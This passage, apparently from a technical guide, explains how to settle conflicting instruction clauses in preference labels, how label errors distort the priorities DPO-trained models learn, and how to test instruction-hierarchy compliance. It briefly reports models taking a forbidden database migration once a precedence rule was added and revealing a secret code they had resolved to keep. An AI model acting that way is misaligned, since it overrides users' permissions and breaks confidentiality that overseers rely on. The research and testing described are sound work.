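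A grade also doesn't reveal mistakes that the judges share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that the entropy of a unanimous vote is zero whether the panel is right or wrong. Nor does a grade tell the model what to write, since no response can follow B two-thirds of the way. Graded labels fit best where the judges' tastes differ and either answer would be acceptable, such as the order in which to list equally serious side effects.

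### Asking the user or amending the rule

A split vote can be a sign that the assistant should ask the user. If the judges disagree about how formal to be with the pharmacist, she can easily say what she prefers. The patient can't settle the split over A and B, so for her the short answer with a pointer to the leaflet may be a better label. Judges who would choose different clauses might all accept this answer, so the developer should ask them which answers they could accept as well as which they like best. Judge models may be too generous when checking such answers, as they were in Afrasyab's study when judging whether a response admitted that information was missing.

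When deciders keep disagreeing on the same point, the best solution is usually to amend the rule. In Brackin's study, some confirmed contradictions paired a promise about one product, such as Duolingo ABC, with a general statement about the company's practices. The judges' prompt included a rule that statements about different products don't contradict each other, but no rule on whether a general statement covers each product. Adding one would settle every such pair. A model can propose the wording, as RuleForge does, but the developer has to choose which reading to adopt.

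The developer should then relabel every case that the new sentence affects, including those on which the judges agreed, since they may have agreed on the reading that the developer has just rejected. If the judges still disagree, either the rule is still unclear or they are weighing the clauses differently. Once unclear wording is no longer a plausible cause, the developer has to choose which clause takes priority and say so.

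### What to record for each label

Anyone who later questions a label needs to know how it came about. Because Brackin kept each judge's votes, he could show that Gemini had objected to 16 contradictions. His records also showed that 8 of the 33 confirmations came from pairs that were left over from an earlier version of his software and that a newer filter would have removed. For three companies, such a pair was the only evidence of a contradiction.

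A record needs the decider, the rule applied, the votes and the reason. For the pharmacy's contested case, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and resolution | Patient asks about a medicine with fourteen side effects; A and B conflict; give the full list |
| Decider | The developer, after a vote by three judge models (names and versions) |
| Rule applied | "A specific clause is an exception to a general one", with the version and date of the rule |
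| Votes | Two for the full list, one for the short answer, with each judge's name and stated reason |
| Reason | B covers only answers that name a medicine, so A still limits all other answers |

The developer can use the entry for the rule to find every label that has to change if they later decide that brevity should win. If a judge turns out to be unreliable, they can use the entry for the votes to find the cases its vote decided.

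## What wrong labels do to the priorities a model learns

Even a developer who settles contested cases carefully will have some wrong labels. A judge model might miss one of the fourteen side effects, or an annotator might click on the wrong response. The effect on the trained model depends on how many errors there are and which cases they affect. Errors spread evenly over the cases weaken the priority a model learns but rarely change which clause wins. Errors concentrated on one type of clause can reverse the priority for that type, even if the dataset contains few errors overall.

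### Errors spread evenly

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It has the same form as the formula that Buyl and colleagues used for annotators' priorities, but gives a score $r$ to each response instead of a weight to each principle:

$$\Pr(B\succ A)=\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

Here A is the response that follows clause A (under 50 words), B is the response that follows clause B (the full list of side effects), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If labellers who make no mistakes would choose the full list in 90% of conflicts, B's score exceeds A's by a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

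Now suppose that random errors reverse a share $e$ of the labels, and that the full list would win with probability $p$ without them. A label can favour the full list because the labeller chose it and no error occurred, or because the labeller chose the short answer and an error reversed the label. The share of labels that favour the full list is therefore

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and $e$ = 0.2, $q$ is 0.74. The full list still wins, but the margin falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, slightly less than half of what it was.

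The smaller margin also affects what the model writes. If DPO has enough data and fits it exactly, it multiplies the odds of the full list against the short answer by $(q/(1-q))^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the constant in its loss. If $\beta$ = 0.5 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the odds become 81 to 1 for the full list with clean labels. With 20% of the labels reversed, they become about 8 to 1, so one patient in nine gets the short answer instead of one in 82.

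Random errors can't reverse the order as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, but they make the order harder to learn from a few examples. The useful signal is multiplied by $1-2e$, so the model needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to learn a priority equally well, which is 2.8 times as many with 20% errors and 25 times as many with 40%. If a training set has only 25 conflicts of one type, $p$ is 0.9 and 40% of the labels are wrong, there is about a one in five chance that most of the 25 labels favour the wrong clause.

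### Errors concentrated on one type of clause

Suppose the developer has decided that duties to disclose outrank length limits, but the judge model takes every length limit literally. Conflicts between disclosure and length make up 15% of the cases, and 60% of their labels are wrong, compared with 5% for all other conflicts. The table assumes that if every label were correct, the right clause would win 90% of the time in both groups.

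| Type of conflict | Share of cases | Wrong labels | Labels favouring the right clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure against length | 15% | 60% | 42% |
| All others | 85% | 5% | 86% |
| Together | 100% | 13% | 79% |

Only 13% of all labels are wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, the labels would still clearly support every priority. But in conflicts between disclosure and length, the labels favour brevity. Under the same assumptions as before, the trained model would give the full list in only 34% of cases.

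A single misreading can easily produce an error rate of 60%, because a judge that always misreads a clause gets nearly every case that depends on it wrong. More data of the same kind only makes the model more certain of the wrong priority. A majority vote doesn't help either if the judges share the misreading.

A developer who checks 100 random labels would find about 13 errors, about nine of them among the 15 conflicts between disclosure and length. The developer could miss this concentration because 13% is well below the 20% to 40% that *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives for datasets used in alignment. Sorting the checked labels by type of conflict would show the problem. Even 20 labels of each type would be enough here, because about 12 would be wrong for conflicts between disclosure and length, compared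 with about one for a typical type.

### Experiments that flip labels at random

Gao and colleagues trained a small, 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in conversations. They used a larger model trained on human preferences as the standard of quality, so they knew the correct label for every pair of responses. They then reversed between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained the small model with DPO, and counted how often its responses beat those of the starting model.

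When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Making the model stay closer to its starting point, a common remedy for noisy data, generally didn't help. Removing pairs the labeller had little confidence in helped with some kinds of errors.

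They also tried three kinds of errors: purely random ones, ones that were more likely when two responses were close in quality, and ones from a labeller whose scores contained random error. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, and they concluded that the rate matters, not the type. This holds only for the kinds they tested, in which the correct label remains the more likely one for every pair. None of them can therefore produce a reversal like the one between disclosure and length.

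Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found a pattern in reward models that matches the derivation above. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. But the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, so they still picked the better response but were much less confident. The other two results are worse than they look, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. One model kept 79% of its best accuracy, which would leave it at 55% if its best was 70%.

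Newer tests confirm that plain DPO gets steadily worse as random label errors increase. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, had GPT-5 compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, measured how often a trained model ranked new pairs correctly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, flipped labels marking which of two responses is safer, then counted how often a safety classifier rated the trained model's responses unsafe. The table gives their results for plain DPO.

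| Model and task | Measure | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversation | Wins against starting model | 85.4% | – | 80.4% | – | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Wins against starting model | 72.2% | – | 64.6% | – | 56.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B, conversation | New pairs ranked correctly | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, safety | Responses called unsafe | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% | – |

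The original datasets already contain errors, so the labels in the 0% column aren't clean. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% at random leaves 45% wrong, which is close to pure noise. This may explain one of Wang and colleagues' results for reward models. They had the starting model write 20 responses, let a reward model pick the best, and compared that pick with the starting model's usual response. With Qwen-3-1.7B on conversations, the pick won 63.4% of the time when the reward model was trained on the original labels. After 40% of the labels were flipped, it won only 43.9% of the time, so using that reward model was worse than using none.

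### Errors that favour short responses

Cho and colleagues also ran a test closer to the pharmacy's problem. They flipped pairs according to the length of the responses, rather than at random, so that the labels favoured shorter ones. A judge that took every word limit literally would make similar errors. They compared plain DPO with their own method, GAPO, and with Dr.DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) designed to withstand flipped labels. The table gives the share of new pairs that Pythia-2.8B ranked correctly.

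| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random flips | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO, flips by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr.DPO, random flips | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr.DPO, flips by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, flips by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

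Flipping 10% of the labels by length hurt plain DPO more than flipping 40% at random. DPO's scores don't fall steadily as more labels are flipped, so the exact figures are probably uncertain by a few points, but the gap is large. Dr.DPO did better than DPO at every rate of random flips. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length, it did worse than DPO and ranked more new pairs wrongly than correctly.

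Dr.DPO probably fails because it gives more weight to pairs that fit what the model has already learned. When errors are random, the pairs that don't fit are often mislabeled. But "shorter is better" is an easy pattern to learn, so the model soon fits the flipped pairs, and the correct ones start to look like mistakes.

GAPO held up better, although at 40% it only equalled plain DPO. It tests how much the model's preference on each pair would weaken if the model changed slightly, and gives less weight to pairs where it would weaken more. This is a weak way of finding errors. In a test with 20% random flips, only 30.1% of the pairs that received the least weight were flipped, compared with 16.9% of those that received the most.

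Methods of this kind can also discount correct labels for rare exceptions. CompassDPO, for example, trains partly on the reversed label for the pairs that most contradict the preference the model is forming. If most labels for conflicts in a training set favour short answers and a few correctly favour a long list of side effects, the method may treat those few as errors. A developer who wants the model to learn an exception should check the model's performance on it before using such a method.

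### Whether the results apply to priorities

Most of these experiments flipped general judgements about which response is better, and none flipped labels that record which of two clauses should win, so applying their results to priorities is an inference. There is some reason to expect it to hold, since DPO's arithmetic is the same whether a pair's label reflects quality or a rule about clauses.

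Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring how wrong labels affect a learned priority. They trained on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and not on its helpfulness labels. When the two labels favour different responses, training on the safety label puts safety above helpfulness, much as a developer might put disclosure above brevity. Flipping 30% of the safety labels raised the share of unsafe responses from 57.1% to 69.1%. But they flipped labels across the whole dataset, including pairs where one response was both safer and more helpful, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on the priority.

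Priorities are also likely to be more fragile than general quality. A training set may contain thousands of pairs that teach a model to write clearly, but only a few dozen in which a disclosure clause conflicts with a length limit. Labelling errors about priorities are also more likely to follow a pattern, because misreading one rule affects every case it applies to. Buyl and colleagues' comparison of reward models and the language models trained with them suggests that priorities don't necessarily pass from one to the other.

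### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can correct for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed such a loss, called robust DPO or rDPO. In the form printed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)-\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

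where $\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with the label as given, $\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)$ is the loss with the label reversed, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that a label is wrong. The second term subtracts what the wrong labels are expected to contribute. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, the ordinary loss counts 1.33 times and the reversed loss counts −0.33 times. Averaged over random errors, the wrong labels cancel out exactly, and what remains is the loss the model would have had with clean labels.

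The correction removes the bias but not the need for more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of parameters. This agrees with the estimate above that 40% errors call for about 25 times as much data. The proof requires $\epsilon$ to be below one half.

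rDPO helped in all the tests with random flips at high rates, but by very different amounts. With 40% of the labels flipped, Wang and colleagues report that it raised Llama-3.2-3B's win rate on conversations from plain DPO's 69.8% to 84.4%. They searched for the best setting of each method, which a developer without clean data for comparison can't easily do. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), plain DPO with flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons against DPO with clean labels when 10% were flipped, and 34.5% when 30% were. Over three flip rates, it averaged 40.7%. rDPO averaged 45.3% even though it was given the true rate, so it recovered about half of the loss. The paper's own method, which weights each pair by its estimated reliability, won more than half of the comparisons at every rate.

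Usually nobody knows the error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts it at 5% to 20% for most real annotation, while Wang and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 40%. They also point out that a wrong guess at the rate can make rDPO worse than the ordinary loss.

For conflicting clauses, the larger problem is that the formula assumes the same error rate everywhere. In the example with disclosure and length, the overall rate is 13%, and a developer might well measure it correctly. An ideal model trained with rDPO learns the preference $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. For disclosure against length, the labels favour the right clause 42% of the time, and the correction lowers this to 39%. For all other conflicts, it raises the figure from 86% to 99%, above the true 90%. So correcting with the average rate makes the reversed priority slightly worse and overstates the others. If the developer measured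 the rate for each type of conflict, the formula would recover 90% for both. But when 60% of the labels for disclosure against length are wrong, it would be simpler to find out why the judge makes these errors and relabel those cases.

Wang and colleagues' own method, UDPO, doesn't need the exact rate. It uses the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin between the two responses and $\eta$ the assumed error rate. They prove that the method still finds the right preference if the true rate is lower than $\eta$, and that one value of $\eta$ is enough for errors that vary from case to case, as long as it is at least as high as the highest rate. But $\eta$ has to be below one half, so the 60% in the example is out of reach.

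The proof also assumes that one response is always truly better and that labellers disagree only because of errors. A cautious developer might set $\eta$ to 45%. An ideal model would then learn that any clause favoured by more than 55% of the labels should always win. This is fine if the developer has a firm rule and the other labels are mistakes. But if 60% of pharmacists prefer the full list and 40% have good reasons to prefer the short answer, the model would learn that the full list is always better, despite a real difference of opinion.

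### Training on graded labels

The oldest way to train on a graded label, such as 0.67 for a 2–1 vote, is conservative DPO (cDPO). Its loss combines the loss for the label and the loss for its reverse in proportion to the grade $\hat p$:

$$-\left[\hat p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This loss is lowest when the model's own preference, $\sigma(\Delta)$, equals the grade. Plain DPO, by contrast, keeps pushing the two responses apart. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a third version, GDPO, which multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on the grade:

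$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

Under GDPO, a unanimous label has its full effect, a label of 0.67 has about a third of that effect, and a label of 0.5 has none. An evenly divided panel is therefore equivalent to dropping the case, and the model keeps whatever priority it had before.

The paper compared the three losses on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with a larger model supplying the grades. The differences were modest on summaries and conversations but large on everyday planning tasks, such as listing the steps for going to see a film, where many of the grades were far from certain. A judge model preferred the small model's plans to GPT-4's in 66% of comparisons after training with plain DPO, 36% after cDPO and 72% after GDPO.

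cDPO did worst at writing plans even though, on average, it was the best of the three at predicting which response the grader would prefer. The paper attributes this to the difference between matching preferences and producing good text. In a pharmacy example, suppose the model starts by giving the short answer nine times out of ten, and two-thirds of the judges favour the full list. With $\beta$ = 0.5, cDPO multiplies the odds of the full list by four and then stops. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, so the model still gives the short answer 69% of the time. It has learned how divided the judges are, but the answer that most of them rejected is still its usual one.

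The grades came from a model, not from votes, and the models are old, so the exact figures may not carry over. But cDPO also showed little benefit in the 2026 tests, where researchers gave every pair the same grade, slightly below 1, to allow for errors. It averaged 36.8% in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared with 40.7% for plain DPO, and did about as well as plain DPO in Wang and colleagues' tests. A developer who wants graded labels to weaken the push from close decisions should probably start with something like GDPO. GDPO still moves the model towards the majority's answer, only more slowly, so it doesn't teach the model to give each answer to a suitable share of users.

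### When raters rank clauses differently

Random errors and real disagreement can produce the same labels. If 60% of the labels favour the short answer, it could be that everybody prefers it but 40% of the labels are wrong, or that nobody made a mistake but 40% of the raters prefer the full list. A model trained on these labels without knowing who gave them learns the same weak preference in both cases.

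*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, calls whatever affects the labels but is missing from the training data hidden context. This includes differences between raters, and also differences in the question they were asked. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines such labels according to a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If raters compare all options equally often, the learned scores rank the options by their average share of wins against all the others:

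$$\text{Borda}(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\Pr(a\succ b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of options, and $\Pr(a\succ b)$ is the share of all raters, whatever their views, who prefer $a$ to $b$.

The Borda ranking can differ from what most raters want. Suppose 60 raters put brevity first, disclosure second and a friendly tone third, and the other 40 put disclosure first, tone second and brevity third. Each pair of these clause types conflicts equally often in the training set.

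| Clause type | Wins against disclosure | Wins against brevity | Wins against tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Brevity | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Tone | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer brevity to disclosure, but disclosure has the highest average win rate because every rater prefers it to tone. A Bradley-Terry model with one score for each type of clause would predict that disclosure beats brevity 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer disclosure. If the developer removed the conflicts involving tone, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that brevity beats disclosure 60% of the time. The relative position of two types of clause therefore depends partly on which other conflicts the generating model wrote.

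Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this also gives raters a reason to misstate their views. If the 60 raters who favour brevity claimed to prefer tone to disclosure, the average for disclosure would fall to 40% and brevity would come first. Paid annotators probably wouldn't do this, but a company's legal and marketing departments might if both were labelling cases for its assistant.

The theorem applies to options that the model scores on one scale, such as several responses to the same question. Extending it to types of clause assumes that the model learns something like a general ranking of them. A large model might instead learn each combination separately, and would then put brevity above disclosure when those two conflict, as the majority wants. The outcome probably depends on the model and on how many examples of each combination it sees.

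In either case, the developer can often state the hidden context in the prompt. If some raters chose the full list because they imagined a patient and others chose the short answer because they imagined a pharmacist, both labels may be right. Adding the user's role to each prompt lets the model learn when to give which answer. This doesn't help if the raters imagined the same patient and still disagreed.

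## Testing which priorities the trained model learned

After training a model on resolved conflicts, the developer still doesn't know what the model will do when clause A (stay under 50 words) conflicts with clause B (list every side effect). Wrong labels may have taught it the wrong priority. The labels may have been right but too few to change its earlier behaviour. Or the model may favour the full list but be unable to name all fourteen effects. The developer can distinguish these possibilities by varying the order and source of the clauses and running the same tests on the model from before training.

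### A test procedure

1. Before training, set aside two groups of conflicts. The first contains cases on which the deciders agree or that a written rule settles. The second contains contested cases. Some of the conflicts in the first group should be of types that the training set doesn't include.
2. Give the model each clause alone, for the same medicines, and measure how often it obeys. For B, put the leaflet in the prompt so that the test doesn't depend on what the model knows about the medicine.
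3. Write each conflict in several versions. Put both clauses in the system message, in both orders. Then put one in the system message and the other in the user message, and swap them.
4. Run every version several times, on the model before and after training. Record whether each response satisfies only A, only B or neither, and count separately any that ask the user or point to the leaflet.
5. Calculate how often each type of clause wins, and compare the result with the intended order.

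The win rate of B over A is

$$W_B=\frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of responses that satisfy only A and only B.

The intended winner depends on the version. If disclosure should outrank brevity within one message, B should win in both orders. If the patient asks for a complete list and the system message contains only A, A should win because the system message outranks the patient's request. A model that gives the full list in every version has learned to put disclosure above brevity but not to follow the ranking of senders.

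With 100 held-out conflicts, the margin of error on a win rate is up to ten percentage points. Repeated runs and reordered versions of one conflict don't count as additional conflicts, because they use the same medicine and wording.

### Preferences that ignore rank

The check on each clause alone comes from studies of conflicts between senders. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. They combined each task with six pairs of contradictory clauses, including English or French, capitals or lower case, and at least 300 words or under 50. They put one clause of each pair in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 cases.

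The models obeyed a single clause 75% to 91% of the time when there was no other clause to follow. When clauses conflicted, they followed the one in the system message only 10% to 46% of the time, averaged over several ways of writing the prompt. The models could mostly carry out the instructions, so the main problem was that they chose the wrong one.

Geng and colleagues then put both clauses in the user message without ranking them, and measured the models' built-in preference between clauses $c_1$ and $c_2$:

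$$CB=\frac{R_{c_1}-R_{c_2}}{R_{c_1}+R_{c_2}}$$

Here $R_{c_1}$ is the share of responses that satisfy only $c_1$, averaged over both orders. A value of 0.5, which many models exceeded, means $c_1$ wins 75% of the time. All six models preferred lower case to capitals and at least ten sentences to fewer than five. They differed on word limits. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured answers under 50 words, and Llama-3.1-8B favoured answers over 300.

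The pharmacy's developer would therefore find opposite habits before training, depending on the model. If the developer trained Qwen to put brevity first, A might win nearly every test afterwards, and the training could look successful even if it had changed nothing. Running the same test before training would show whether A already won that often.

Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two. The gains were inconsistent, so the held-out set should include new types of conflict as well as new cases.

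Some newer models still fail to prioritise the system message, even though they can follow each clause on its own. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of clauses about format, wording and style. Each model obeyed single clauses at least 94% of the time, but when clauses conflicted, the system message's clause won anywhere from 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst case, a simple classifier could predict the winner from the type of clause, the style of wording and which clause was in the system message. Its accuracy was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

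### Order, sender and label

A clause in the system message also comes first and often reads like a policy, so a test that only swaps senders can't show whether a model responds to the sender, the position or the wording. In *Position, Role or Label?* (October 2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its sender and the label that names its source. They wrote 1,080 scenarios in which up to five instructions can't all be followed, for example five ways of capitalising a field name. Programs scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, most of which were tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

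When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first one won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the same lines were in separate messages, the first won only 23% to 63% of the time. In the system message, the second line also won less often than the first in every model, 11% to 36% of the time.

This matters for the pharmacy because both its clauses are in the system message, with A first. These models would probably follow A because of its position, even if they had no preference for brevity. Training on a label based on OpenAI's broader wording, under which the later instruction wins, would have to overcome this tendency. In an invented example, B wins 20% of the time when A comes first and 90% when B comes first. The model is mostly following the order, but the 55% average makes it look indifferent. Developers should therefore report the results for each order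 as well as the average.

Putting a policy in the system message didn't reliably help it win either. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation won less often as a real system message than as a user message with the same words and label, by 6 to 49 points across all the models. This may be because the chat formats put tool descriptions in the system message next to the policy, since the drop didn't appear in formatting tasks without tools. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models generally gave the most weight to the operator's policy. When it came first, it won 63% and 76% of its conflicts with later lines in those models, compared with at most 42% in any Qwen model.

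Laddha and colleagues show, with an example and with their forecasts, that results for pairs of clauses don't determine what happens when three conflict. If the pharmacy also had a clause against long lists, the developer would have to test all three clauses together. Laddha and colleagues tested only open models, mostly with single-line instructions, so larger commercial models with long system messages may behave differently.

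### Priorities stated in the prompt

A developer can also state the priority in the system message and test whether the model obeys it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* does this with 853 tasks and up to twelve ranks. Each ranked instruction has a number, and the prompt specifies that the lower number wins. The researchers assigned the numbers at random, so always favouring the first clause or a certain type of clause doesn't help.

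A model passes a coding task, for example, only if it writes a working program that follows every winning instruction on matters such as indentation and variable names. The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two priority levels. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. If a model follows each of six winning instructions 87% of the time, independently, it passes only 43% of tasks.

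But the number of conflicts also mattered. With the number of winning instructions fixed, going from six ranks without conflicts to twelve ranks with up to eleven conflicts lowered accuracy by 7 to 24 points. When a larger number marked the higher priority instead of a smaller one, accuracy on the coding tasks fell by about eight points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by six for Qwen3.5-122B. These models now have successors, but the result is a good reason to test a stated priority in more than one wording.

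Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B followed the stated ranks in 95% of conflicts with reasoning, up from 76% without it. Their results also show why a test should report replies that follow neither instruction. Qwen3.5-27B obeyed the ranks in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, but in only 87% of all usable replies.

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested a one-sentence priority rule for conflicts between a user's saved preferences and a "skill" file, in which a developer describes a procedure. For example, the saved preferences say to deploy software to one address and the skill file says to use another. Pandey wrote 52 such scenarios and ran each three times on three models, with and without the rule, which said that the skill file must take "absolute and total precedence". The table shows how often the models followed the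 skill file, first without the rule and then with it.

| Model | Facts | Format | Procedure | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |

The smallest model broke the rule in most factual and procedural conflicts. Its two declines could be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 39 runs of 13 scenarios, but the model clearly didn't obey. The two larger models obeyed more often, though Llama-3.3-70B still broke the rule in 17% of format conflicts.

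GPT-OSS-20B's change on permissions is more worrying. In these cases, the saved preferences forbid an action, such as migrating a database without approval, and the skill file orders it. The model usually didn't take the action without the rule, but usually did once the rule was added. A developer who adds a sentence to settle one type of conflict should therefore rerun the test on every type, because the sentence may change priorities that were already right.

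### What to do with the contested cases

Pandey counted neither source as correct, since no accepted standard ranks a user's saved preferences against a developer's procedures. The contested group needs the same treatment. Its win rates describe what the model does, so the developer should leave them out of the accuracy score.

The model's response rates are still useful when compared with the deciders' votes. If pharmacists split evenly over A and B but the model gives the full list 97% of the time, it has a strong priority that the pharmacists never agreed on. Priorities also varied between Pandey's models: without the rule, Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill file in 97% of permission conflicts and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%.

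The developer should also count how often the model mentions the conflict. Pandey's search program found no mention of it in 89% of runs. The program could miss some phrasings, which would make the true share lower, so Pandey is wrong to call 89% a lower bound. In 63% of all runs, the model called a tool and wrote no text, so the true share is probably between 63% and 89%.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

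Suppose the developer wants the full list to take priority, but it often doesn't. The table gives invented scores for four versions of the pharmacy's model, each with a different problem. The win rates leave out responses that satisfy neither clause, which are counted in a separate row.

| Invented result | Random label errors | Systematic label errors | Old preference remains | Can't carry it out |
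|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all effects when B is alone | 97% | 97% | 97% | 55% |
| Stays under 50 words when A is alone | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong training labels, in a checked sample of A–B conflicts | 40% | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| B's win rate before training | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| B's win rate after training | 66% | 35% | 20% | 93% |
| Satisfies neither clause after training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 44% |
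| Right clause wins in other types of conflict | 66% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

If the training labels contain random errors, the model moves towards the right clause but not far enough, and it is about equally weak on every type of conflict. If the errors are systematic, the model moves the wrong way, but only on the type of conflict that the labeller misread. In both cases, the model can obey each clause alone, and a check of the training labels finds the errors. The remedy is to correct the labels, starting with any type of conflict on which the model moved the wrong way.

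**An old preference.** Here the labels are right, and the model can give the full list, but it strongly favoured short answers before training and still does. Fitting these labels exactly using DPO with $\beta$ = 0.5 would have raised B's win rate from 10% to about 99%, so a rate of 20% suggests too few conflicts of this type or too little training. The developer should add more of these conflicts. If B wins on the training cases but loses on the held-out ones, the model has memorised examples without learning the priority, and the new conflicts should be more varied.

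**Inability.** The last model chooses the right clause but often leaves out effects, even when B is alone, so its answers are both too long and incomplete. Conflicts make little difference to this model, which gives a complete list in 52% of conflicts and 55% of cases without a conflict. On a measure like Chen and colleagues' conflict resistance, that is a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.20 for the model with the old preference. More preference pairs about priorities won't help the last model, which needs training in writing complete lists.

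Real results will often mix these patterns, and reading the model's reasoning can help to separate them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) sorts failures by the first step that went wrong: the model overlooked an instruction, saw the conflict but chose the wrong side, or chose correctly but then wrote an answer that didn't follow its choice. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that it mustn't reveal a secret code, then revealed the code in its answer while paraphrasing its instructions.

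The mix of errors also changed with the length of the conversation. On conflicts over formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly chose the wrong side when the conflicting messages were next to each other, but mostly overlooked the system message's instruction when several unrelated exchanges separated them. A pharmacy assistant that passes every test on the first question may still fail on the ninth, so some held-out conflicts should come late in a conversation.

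The written reasoning may not show what determined the answer, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it only as evidence. If the cause is still unclear, the developer can have people check a few hundred labels for the type of case that fails, then train a copy of the original model on only those labels. If the copy favours the full list, the old labels were probably the cause.
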